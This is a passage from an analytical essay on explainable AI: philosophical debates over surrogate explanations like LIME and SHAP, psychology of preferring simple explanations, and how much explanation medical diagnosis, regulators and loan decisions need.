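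When LIME omits a feature, readers can't tell whether the feature has no effect on the prediction (flagging) or has an effect that LIME has set aside (focus). Biologists know that real bats reproduce sexually, so they won't mistake the assumption of asexual reproduction for a discovery. But a doctor who sees a weight of zero for feature B doesn't know whether B affects the prediction.

Fleisher treats these benefits only as evidence that a falsehood is a useful idealisation. A worthless model can also be simple, so a surrogate must predict well too. He concedes that successful uses may be rare, since popular methods often give conflicting results and can be manipulated. His argument shows that surrogates can give understanding, but not that any particular one does.

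### Sullivan's test

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to tell useful idealisations from deceptive ones. Her example of a deceptive one comes from a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. The gas law is also false in detail, so the nitrogen model's problem can't just be that it contained a falsehood.

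Sullivan asks about four things:

- Purpose: what is the explanation for, and does that purpose suit the setting?
- Practice: what kind of idealisation does the method use, and what justifies it?
- Ideals and rules: what values govern this kind of idealisation, and does the method pass a test based on them?
- Presentation: do users understand the explanation's purpose and limits?

An explanation fails if it does badly on any of these or if they don't fit together. Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that explanation methods practise minimalist idealisation, as described by the philosopher Michael Strevens. This means keeping only the factors that make a difference to the outcome and distorting only those that don't. She then suggests some possible rules, where b is the black box and e is the explanation:

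- Map: e(x) = b(x) for every input x.
- Elimination: if we remove any features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the black box still makes the same decision.
- Probability: another rule, such as map, holds with a probability above some threshold.

We can apply these to the surrogate that LIME fits to the patient model when only 3% of patients have B and all patients are weighted equally. The surrogate gives B a weight of zero, so it predicts high risk (above 0.2) for everyone with A and low risk for everyone else. If a doctor asks why the model flagged a patient with A alone, minimalist idealisation is suitable because the doctor wants to know what made the difference.

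The surrogate fails the map rule because its output differs from the model's for every patient with B. The outputs match for the other 97% of patients, so the surrogate passes the probability version at a threshold of 95% but not at 99%.

Sullivan's elimination rule has no clear result here because the model needs some value for B, and the rule doesn't specify how to "remove" it. If an analyst averages over the values of B in the data, the patient's risk is 0.294, which is still high, so the surrogate passes. If the analyst tries both values, adding B lowers the risk to 0.1, so the surrogate fails.

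The presentation is also poor, because a doctor who sees a weight of zero for B will probably conclude that B never matters. A slightly longer explanation, such as "Patients with A are at high risk unless they also have B," would prevent this and is true of every patient with A.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail if minimalist idealisation is their aim. She cites a 2019 comparison in which even the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. Other researchers have built models in which LIME and SHAP fail to reveal the most important feature. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly.

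But the map rule seems too strict. LIME is designed to fit only near one case, and the gas law would also fail the rule because it is wrong at high pressure. A fairer rule would require agreement only within a stated range. LIME would still have difficulty meeting it, because its weights don't show where they stop applying.

The question about purpose is perhaps the most useful part of Sullivan's framework. Someone refused a loan may want to know why, or how to get approved next time. Advice on getting approved can leave out race or sex, which the applicant can't change, even if one of them was the main reason for the refusal. An explanation of the refusal would be deceptive if it left out that reason. Advice must fit the world as well as the model, so telling someone to change one feature and keep the others fixed is useless if the features change together in real life.

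Sullivan also points out that local explanations are unusual idealisations because they distort the general pattern to bring out a single case, whereas scientists usually do the reverse. She suggests that this might be a new kind of idealisation, "hasty generalization", but insists that its defenders would have to justify it.

Sullivan considers one remedy, using several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. In the patient example, the narrow version of LIME reveals the effect of B that the broad version misses. But someone has to decide how to weigh explanations that conflict, and several at once may overwhelm the reader. She therefore suspects this remedy suits only engineers who audit models. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose pairing explanations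 specifically to stop readers from drawing false conclusions that an explanation never stated.

### Truth or successful use?

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that researchers should stop using the word "explanation" for neural networks. Most philosophical accounts require everything in an explanation to be true (the factivity condition). Surrogates don't meet this condition because they are false somewhere. Adrian Erasmus and colleagues had argued that a list of all the network's weights does meet it, because the output follows logically from the weights and the input. In their view, complexity doesn't stop something from being an explanation.

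Páez replies that readers can't connect the weights to the input's features, because each feature's effect depends on all the others. He adds that nobody can verify the weights, because many sets of weights would give equivalent results. He also objects that a list of weights describes one particular object, while the theory of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues apply requires general laws.

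The claim about verification is wrong for anyone who has the network. A developer can read every weight from a file, and the researchers who studied weight-sparse transformers switched off single weights to see what they did. Equivalent sets of weights show only that outsiders can't work out the weights from the predictions. The claim about connecting weights with features is more convincing, but it shows that a true account can be unintelligible, not that none exists. Levins described the same conflict in ecology.

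Páez proposes instead that people understand a model if they can successfully use what they know about it, for example to predict what it would do in other circumstances, to repair it or to exploit it. A surrogate then needs only to be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. How much detail it needs depends on the user. A scientist may need a thorough account of causes, while a small decision tree may be enough for other users.

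Experimenters can test understanding in this sense, but the tests Páez cites provide only limited support for simple explanations. Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues found that heat maps showing which parts of an image mattered to a network hardly helped people predict its output for new images. Van der Waa and colleagues gave people a system's advice with rules, with counterfactual examples (which show what would have changed the advice) or with no explanation. The rules helped people identify the factor behind a piece of advice but not predict the advice in new situations, and the counterfactual examples helped with neither task.

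Páez takes such results as a reason to prefer general surrogates to local explanations, but by his own standard even the rules gave only partial understanding. His main example of a useful surrogate, a list of rules for predicting strokes, doesn't support him either. The researchers trained it directly on patient data, so it is an inherently interpretable model, not a surrogate.

### Reasons instead of mechanisms

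Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks that people often need only the kind of reason they give one another to judge whether a decision was justified. If a council bans tall buildings, residents may want to know that the councillors hoped to protect nearby parks, but scans of the councillors' brains would not help them.

Zerilli builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, we can often guess a chess program's next move from the position on the board and the aim of winning, without knowing anything about its code. Zerilli thinks that talking about a model's beliefs is worthwhile if it makes the model easier to predict, but he doesn't say that those beliefs are like a person's.

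In his view, an explanation is often good enough for judging a decision if it is brief and lets people predict the model's behaviour much better than chance. It doesn't have to describe the model's inner workings. His best example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Knowing that it treated snow as a sign of a wolf is enough to reject its reasoning. The researchers who introduced LIME chose the training pictures to produce this fault, so the example shows that a short explanation can expose a bad model, but not how often this happens.

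Zerilli's evidence that short reasons can predict complex models is weaker. His example is a tool with 137 variables that American authorities use to estimate offenders' risk of reoffending. He says that age and the number of previous convictions are enough to predict the tool's behaviour. But the 2018 study he cites, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, showed that these two variables predict reoffending about as accurately as the tool does. Similar accuracy does not establish fidelity to the tool, because two methods that are each right 65% of the time can disagree on up to 70% of offenders.

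An explanation can also predict a model's scores accurately without showing whether a decision was justified. Zerilli imagines a tool that uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race, and an explanation that cites race instead. He considers this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. But a court might accept a score based on criminal history and reject one based on race. Two brief explanations could predict the scores equally well and lead the court to opposite conclusions, so someone has to find out which features the model uses.

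Zerilli wants deeper explanations in some cases, such as when a short reason doesn't predict the model's behaviour, when the reason is a correlation nobody can make sense of, or when engineers have to repair a fault. He limits his argument to supervised models, which learn from labelled examples and which he considers too simple to have hidden motives.

### Why simple explanations seem true

Even a legitimate idealisation can mislead readers who trust it too much, and experiments suggest that people tend to trust simple explanations. This evidence predates most research on explaining AI and concerns causes in general. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) reports four experiments in which the simpler explanation was the one with fewer causes. In a typical task, a patient has two symptoms. One disease could have caused both, or two diseases could each have caused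 one.

Other things being equal, people preferred the explanation with a single disease. They also preferred more probable explanations. When the two preferences conflicted, people generally didn't choose the pair of diseases until it was about four times as probable as the single one. If 1 patient in 300 has the single disease and 1 in 100 has both of the others, the pair is three times as probable, but people would still tend to choose the single disease.

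Lombrozo concludes that people use simplicity to judge how probable an explanation is when they have no clear information about probability. This is often sensible, because a patient is usually less likely to have two independent diseases than one. But it is risky with surrogates, because readers who don't know a surrogate's fidelity may take its brevity as a sign that it is true, even though an analyst chose how brief to make it, for example by setting the number of features in LIME.

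People don't always prefer the simpler explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment in which 544 adults compared a simple and a complex explanation in one of three situations. They preferred the simple explanation most strongly when choosing between one cause and two causes of two independent effects, and modestly when choosing between one cause and two causes jointly producing a single effect. In the third situation, they preferred the complex explanation.

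Where the preference was strongest, the single cause accounted for both effects, so it was also the broader explanation. People may therefore have been choosing breadth as much as simplicity. If so, they might also favour general explanations of a model over particular ones, but these experiments didn't test that. *Inside Ockham's Razor* notes that many studies use this kind of task, such as one in which a clock's several faults might come from a single misplaced part or from two separate defects. The evidence is therefore narrower than their number suggests.

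Vrantsidis, a psychologist who has worked with Lombrozo, recommends thinking about absent or unmentioned causes to avoid oversimplifying, according to Neuroscience News. Someone following this advice while reading a surrogate would ask about features missing from the list, such as B.

### Whether detail improves decisions

In *Too much, too little, or just right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues studied how 17 people understood a music recommender. The researchers varied how truthful the explanations were about the system (soundness) and how much of it they described (completeness). Some explanations were high on both, some were medium on both, and others were high on only one.

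Completeness mattered more than soundness for how accurately participants understood the system. Participants also found more complete explanations more worth the effort of reading. The evidence is weak because only a few people read each version.

The result also may not favour general explanations. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) equates completeness with generality and soundness with accuracy about a particular case. But the more complete explanations in the experiment also contained more information, so the benefit may have come from the extra detail rather than from generality.

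The strongest evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018), which reports randomised experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. All versions of the model made the same predictions, but each version used either two or eight features and either showed or hid its calculations.

Participants who saw the two-feature model's calculations were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its advice when that advice was good. Seeing calculations also made people worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake by the model, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

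Low fidelity can't explain these failures, because participants saw the model's real calculations. By Páez's standard they had gained some understanding, since they could predict the model's output. So had the observers who predicted language models' answers better after reading the models' explanations. But predicting a model's output accurately doesn't show whether that output is right. To judge that, participants also had to know something about apartments and think to use that knowledge. The experiments tested simple linear models on a task that needed little expertise, so the results might differ for experts who use a surrogate of a complex model.

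A 2026 experiment, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, measured participants' preferences and performance. The explanations covered the data behind an AI system, not single predictions. They were summaries or detailed accounts, shown all at once or step by step. Participants found the summaries more comfortable to use. Detailed explanations shown all at once didn't consistently help them criticise the data better than the summaries did. When participants could open the details step by step, they took in much more information and reported about as much mental effort as those who read summaries. The researchers conclude that detail helps only if users receive it in a suitable way.

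People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to which explanation will improve their decisions. They may like a summary because it is easy to read and believe it because it is simple, even if it omits something important. Adding detail doesn't reliably help either, since it can distract people from a mistake they would otherwise have noticed. To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, developers have to compare people's decisions with and without it, including in cases where the model is wrong.

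## How much explanation does medical diagnosis need?

Doctors usually need only a brief explanation of a single diagnosis, especially when a second test can check it. But before a hospital uses a model, someone needs a much fuller explanation of how it works in general, because a model that has learned a dangerous pattern can still look accurate in ordinary evaluations. Experiments with clinicians provide little evidence that explanations of single predictions protect them from a faulty model.

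### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes/no outcomes. A less accurate system that learned readable rules found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

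Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A model that used this pattern to decide on admissions could send home the patients whom intensive care had been saving. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern. They knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained, so they decided not to use them. They chose logistic regression instead because, although it had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, anyone could find that weight and change it.

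Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using an additive model with some pairwise interactions, the design behind explainable boosting machines. Their data covered 14,199 patients, with 46 features for each. On held-out patients, this readable model was no less accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees.

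The model has 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features, and each has its own graph. The graph for asthma again showed lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate was odd because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently recorded every normal rate as zero.

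An analyst can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the average prediction. But the analyst has to use medical knowledge to set the correct size of the effect, because the data contain little information about asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Deleting the term may also fix only part of the problem, since related features, such as wheezing, could have some of the same effect.

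Explanations of single cases could easily have missed the rule. A reviewer would first have to come across a patient with asthma. If 5% of patients have it, there is a 36% chance that 20 randomly chosen cases include none. The explanation would also have to include features that lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 terms, too many to examine in full, so they explained its predictions for three patients by showing the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. A list like that would have left out asthma, which lowered the predicted risk in the first model.

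A doctor who saw asthma listed as a reason for low risk might well have noticed that something was wrong. With a neural network, though, the doctor would need to look at many more cases to find out whether asthma lowered the predicted risk for everyone or only for some patients. In the additive model, one graph shows this, apart from any interactions that involve asthma, which have their own graphs.

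Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on how people use the model. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die given the care patients normally get, while a doctor deciding on admission wants to know who would die if sent home. Anyone who noticed this difference could have predicted trouble for all groups that receive extra care, even without the graphs, but the graphs showed which groups those were.

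### Validation or explanation?

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that hospitals should rely on thorough validation of AI systems instead of explanations of single predictions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that the three accept that explanations can be useful for examining a model in general, but doubt their use for a single patient. A doctor often can't tell whether the explanation of one prediction makes sense and relies on intuition instead. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, for example, the doctor knows where the important pixels are but not what the network detected there.

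Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. Health records contain features that doctors understand. If an explanation highlights a patient's weight and blood sugar, the doctor can judge whether the prediction is sensible and report a problem if it isn't. This reply addresses whether doctors can understand an explanation, but not whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Popular methods can be wrong about the effect of a feature that doctors understand, as Shapley values are for feature B in the patient model.

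Another objection is that doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Persuasive theories have also done harm. For a long time, surgeons treating breast cancer removed far more tissue than necessary because they believed this would keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. On this view, doctors need evidence that a model works more than an account of how it works. Some proponents call a general preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretability, arguing that a model's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output, so the most accurate model doesn't always help patients most.

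Cinà and colleagues think hospitals need not choose between evidence and explanation, because they can demand both. They add that trials are slow and expensive, so developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial. They also find the comparison with drugs misleading, noting that only specialists may operate X-ray machines because the operator has to understand enough to prevent certain failures.

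The asthma rule shows that this debate should be about validation that measures what happens to patients when a model is used, as a drug trial does for a drug. A test on held-out records measures how well a model predicts outcomes under the care that patients have already received. The asthma rule improves the score on that test because the held-out asthmatic patients also went to intensive care. A trial in which the model influenced admissions could have exposed the rule, though perhaps only after patients had died. Reading the model first was cheaper and safer, but it can't replace a trial, because nobody will question a harmful pattern that looks plausible.

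### Trusting a model and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in trusting a model that nobody can follow. They call their view computational reliabilism. It holds that people may believe a system's results if the process that produced them is right most of the time. The evidence for this comes from outside the model:

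- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether results depend on quirks of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

For example, hospital staff may trust software that calculates chemotherapy doses if it has a good record on these points.

Durán and Jongsma also object that if a second algorithm is used to make the first transparent, doctors need a reason to believe the second, which may be equally opaque. This is a fair criticism of heat maps and other post-hoc explanations, although an analyst can at least measure a surrogate's fidelity. It doesn't apply to the pneumonia model, which needs no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma are also not quite consistent, since they say that trust doesn't require transparency but later describe transparency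 as "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing a black box's reliability.

Reliability also varies from place to place. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A hospital therefore needs evidence from patients like its own.

Even when doctors are right to trust an algorithm's prediction, they may disagree about what to do. In one example, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby may develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups could say that they put safety first.

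A little arithmetic shows how both can be reasonable. Let p be the probability of sepsis, H the harm from leaving it untreated until symptoms appear, and h the harm from unnecessary antibiotics. Treating at once is better if p·H is greater than (1 − p)·h, that is, if

p > h/(H + h)

A doctor who thinks leaving sepsis untreated is 20 times as harmful as treating a baby unnecessarily will treat any baby whose risk is above 4.8%, while one who thinks it is only five times as harmful will wait unless the risk is above 16.7%. They will disagree about a baby with a risk of 10%, and a description of the algorithm's inner workings won't help them. They need to know that about 10% of babies with this score develop sepsis, and to discuss how bad each outcome is.

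Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting Explainable AI in Context*, think that post-hoc explanations mostly help engineers. In their view, doctors need an "institutional explanation" of why a system is reliable, right for its task and adjusted to its setting. This kind of explanation is general and has very little depth.

Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson argue that the right amount of explanation depends on who is asking and for what purpose, a view called explanatory pragmatism. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) treat explaining as something people do for a purpose in a particular situation. This fits the asthma rule, which means different things to an insurer and an emergency doctor. But the framework doesn't specify how much explanation any particular user needs. *Explainable AI in healthcare* adds that many people want to know causes, which the available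 methods often can't reveal. A doctor who reads that asthma lowers the predicted risk could conclude that asthma protects patients.

These writers can all accept that hospitals should validate their models. They disagree mainly about whether explaining a single prediction helps a doctor recognise when it is wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* claims that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 review, cites evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and experiments can test both claims.

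### Experiments with clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the most direct test in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After two cases without help, the participants saw a model's predictions for six more. Three came from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had biased. One biased model, for instance, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the participants also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the disease.

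| What participants saw | Change from their accuracy without help (73.0%) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased models did about 2.3 points less damage with heat maps, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out useful protection. But even a 7.2-point reduction would leave more than a third of the damage. The participants judged written cases rather than treating real patients, and real biases may be subtler and so harder to spot.

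Explanations added equally little in a study of brain scans where nobody had tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans under three conditions in turn. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps made with SmoothGrad. If every surgeon read every scan, the last gain is about seven more correct readings out of 875. Because the heat maps came last, even this small gain may be due to practice.

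The review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One found that its 118 participants, who were not medical experts, understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two other kinds. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave heat maps high ratings for clarity and trust. Those ratings don't measure whether heat maps improve diagnoses, and heat maps barely improved them in the experiment with the biased models.

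In 2024, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared particular explanations with more general ones. They asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to interpret chest X-rays with advice said to come from an AI system. Local explanations marked the important area of the X-ray. Those the researchers called global showed similar images from earlier patients to illustrate how the system reached its conclusions.

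| Advice | Accuracy with local explanations | Accuracy with global explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations were also quicker to use, and physicians trusted them more readily whether or not the advice was correct. If we take the averages at face value, local explanations give better results overall whenever more than a quarter of the advice is correct, as it should be for any useful system. But neither kind prevented physicians from being misled by bad advice. These global explanations were also very different from the pneumonia model's graphs, because they consisted of a few similar cases, which don't show a doctor how a model treats all patients.

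More detailed explanations in doctors' own vocabulary may work better. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. The dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with an AI system that explained its diagnoses by specific features of the skin than with one that gave no explanation. In an earlier study by the same group, such explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and trust but not their accuracy. The later gain is small, and because the experiment compared detailed explanations with none, it doesn't show how much of the detail was necessary.

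### One X-ray classifier, four users

In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Most of the collapsed lungs in their test images had already been treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape. The model's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain but only 0.77 for those without one, apparently because it had learned to detect the drain. As with asthma, treatment had affected the data, and the model did worst on untreated patients, who needed it most.

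Four people might want an explanation of such a classifier, and they need different things.

| User | Coverage | Fidelity | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist | The image on the screen, plus the model's known blind spots | The mark has to show where the supposed collapse is | A location and a label |
| Developer | All images, divided into groups such as those with and without drains | High in every group, including rare ones | Enough to identify the cue and remove it |
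| Patient | One case | Simple, but without false reasons | What the model found, how often it is right, and what happens next |
| Regulator | All intended patients, hospitals and machines | Test results have to match performance in use | Purpose, data, results and limits |

The radiologist may have only seconds for each image. A mark on the edge of the lung is useful because she can look there and judge for herself, so it doesn't strictly have to be faithful to the model's computation. Heat maps are a poor way to make such marks. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a study in which heat maps for chest X-rays were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that unstable explanations can add uncertainty. A separate program trained to outline collapsed lungs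 would probably help her more.

Marks on an image don't help when the model wrongly classifies it as normal, because the model has found nothing to mark. For those images, the radiologist needs to know that the model often misses collapsed lungs that have no drain, a general fact she can learn before she starts work.

The developer has weeks instead of seconds and needs to find out that the model relies on drains. A heat map that highlights a drain might give him the idea, but a few heat maps can't show how much the drain matters. He can measure that by comparing the model's performance on images with and without drains, or by digitally removing the drain from an image and running the model again. He should also test the model at other hospitals. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two institutions, one where about 34% of the images showed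 pneumonia and one where about 1% did. The network could score well partly by recognising which institution an image came from. Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.82 at a third.

These tests find only the cues that the developer thinks to test for. Nobody would have thought to look for the signal that lets networks identify a patient's race from X-rays, and no one has fully described it since. A deeper explanation of the network's internals would be most valuable here, if researchers could produce one for a model of this size.

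The patient mainly wants to know what is wrong with her and what her options are. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors should be able to explain what a recommendation means for the patient, including its risks and the alternatives, but don't have to explain the algorithm. Suppose 2% of X-rays at her hospital show a collapsed lung, and the model flags 90% of these and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 images, it correctly flags 18, wrongly flags 49 and misses 2. Her doctor can say, "The software flagged your X-ray. About one in four people it flags has a collapsed lung, so we'll do an ultrasound to find out." This is true and tells her enough to make a decision. "The software saw air around your lung" would sound more like an explanation, but it might be false.

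A regulator has to decide whether the classifier is safe for future patients. She needs results for each important group, including untreated patients, and a clear statement of where the model shouldn't be used. An average AUC for all images would hide the problem with drains. She could approve the classifier without knowing how it works if the tests covered the situations in which hospitals will use it. If some failures are too rare or too dangerous to test, she has more reason to ask how the model reaches its answers.

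### Urgency and independent tests

Doctors have less time for an explanation at the bedside when a case is urgent, so they have to learn more about the model in advance. When pressure builds up around a collapsed lung, the patient can die within minutes, and a doctor who suspects this may have to act after a quick examination. She has no time to study the reasons for the model's diagnosis, but she can know beforehand how often the model raises false alarms and which patients it tends to miss.

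An independent test further reduces the need for explanation because it checks the prediction itself. In the example, an ultrasound of all 67 flagged patients would identify nearly all of the 49 false alarms, even if no one understood the model. It would not help the two patients the model missed, because no one would order a test for them. Independent tests therefore replace explanations of positive results much better than explanations of negative ones. To find the missed patients, a hospital would have to test a sample of the people the model had cleared. Since the model missed only about 2 of every 933 people it cleared, the hospital would have to test hundreds to find one.

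Sometimes no second test can check a model's prediction. If a model predicts that a pneumonia patient would die at home, the doctor can't check this without sending him home, because his survival in hospital wouldn't show whether the model was right. Similarly, in kidney allocation, nobody learns how a discarded kidney would have worked. Doctors have the strongest reason in these cases to ask why the model made its prediction and whether the patient differs from those in the data. A readable model is also most useful in these cases, particularly if there are hours or days to examine how it reached its prediction.

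### What medical-device rules require

American law regulates some software more lightly if it explains its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device. To qualify, it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. In its guidance on this rule, issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, the logic or methods behind it, the data they used and the results of validation. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unusual information about the patient. Most of this is general explanation, with a little about the particular case.

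The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. The X-ray classifier is therefore a device, however good its explanations are, while a pneumonia model that works from patients' records might be exempt if doctors could review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also doesn't apply the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, because a doctor in a hurry can't properly review that basis. The 2026 revision is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if it is otherwise eligible and only one option is medically appropriate.

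Most AI devices can't use the exemption. *Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI* reports that radiology accounts for 77% of the AI-enabled devices the FDA has cleared. Makers have to show that these devices are safe and effective or, more often, substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. No general American rule requires makers to supply heat maps or explain single predictions. The same article describes a framework that radiologists proposed in 2026, which is stricter about the explanations developers choose to supply. These should be technically robust, suited to their users and relevant to the clinical task.

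In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for machine-learning devices. Under these principles, makers should tell each audience what it needs to know about a device's intended use, development, performance and limits, and about its logic "when available". The principles are not binding, and the words "when available" allow for black-box models. The principles are close to what Theunissen and Browning recommend.

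European device law similarly focuses on clinical evidence, risk management and instructions for users, and doesn't specifically require a device to explain each result. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes somewhat further for high-risk systems, which include most AI devices that need an outside body's approval. Hospitals must be able to interpret such a system's output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices.

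Neither American nor European rules specify how faithful an explanation has to be. A developer could satisfy a request for transparency by supplying a heat map with every X-ray, without showing that the maps match what the model does. Regulators might still reject the classifier that looks for drains, since they can demand results for untreated patients, but they would have to know to ask for them.

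## How should the depth of explanation differ between other applications?

An explanation should go deeper when mistakes are serious or permanent, when nobody can check the output in another way, and when readers have the time and knowledge to use the detail. A film recommendation therefore needs almost no explanation, a refused loan needs a short, exact one, and a bank supervisor needs a long one that covers the whole model. Releasing a powerful general-purpose model needs more explanation than anyone can yet give.

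### The factors that fix depth

The purpose of an explanation determines which parts of a model's behaviour it has to cover.

| Purpose | Coverage | What the reader needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contesting a decision | One case | The data that counted, and what would have changed the result |
| Checking a prediction before acting on it | One case | A pointer to evidence the reader can inspect |
| Debugging a model | All inputs, including rare ones | The cause of the error, in enough detail to fix it |
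| Learning about the world | Many cases | A pattern that also holds outside the model |

The other factors determine how much detail is worth having. Suppose someone is deciding whether to read another page of explanation. Let q be the chance that the page leads to a better decision, L the loss that this would avoid, and c the cost of reading. The page is worth reading if

q·L > c

If a reader's time is worth €15 an hour, it is worth spending up to one minute reading an explanation for a 5% chance of avoiding a €5 loss on a bad film, and up to 2 hours and 40 minutes for a 2% chance of avoiding a €2,000 mistake over a loan.

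Each factor affects one of these quantities. A serious or irreversible mistake raises L, and urgency raises c. If readers can't follow the detail, q is close to zero. An independent check also lowers q, because it would catch most of the mistakes the page could reveal.

The formula includes only the reader's own gains and losses, not fairness or the cost to the company that writes the explanation. For example, someone who can't get a loan may deserve a reason even if nothing they do would change the outcome.

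### The ICO and Turing guidance

The most detailed official advice on these choices is the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, was the name of the UK's data protection regulator until 30 September 2026, when it became the Information Commission. The Turing is the national institute for data science and AI. In one part of the guidance, the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?*, they list five factors:

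- domain: the setting and its conventions. A mortgage applicant expects reasons that match normal lending standards.
- impact: how much the decision affects people, from life and death down to which airport ticket counter they queue at
- data: what kind of information the model uses, and whether the person can change it
- urgency: how soon someone has to act
- audience: how much the readers know, with special care for the most vulnerable

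These factors affect the kind of explanation as well as the amount. Customers who are refused a loan because of their spending can change how they spend, so the ICO recommends giving them the reasons. When a decision is urgent, people mostly want to know what happens next and whether the system is safe, so the reasons can be given later.

The list omits whether a prediction can be checked independently, which I expect to matter as much as urgency. If a bank's model flags a card payment as fraud, the bank can ask the customer whether she made it. If a model predicts that an applicant won't repay a loan and the bank refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. The refusal therefore needs more explanation, even where the two decisions have a similar impact.

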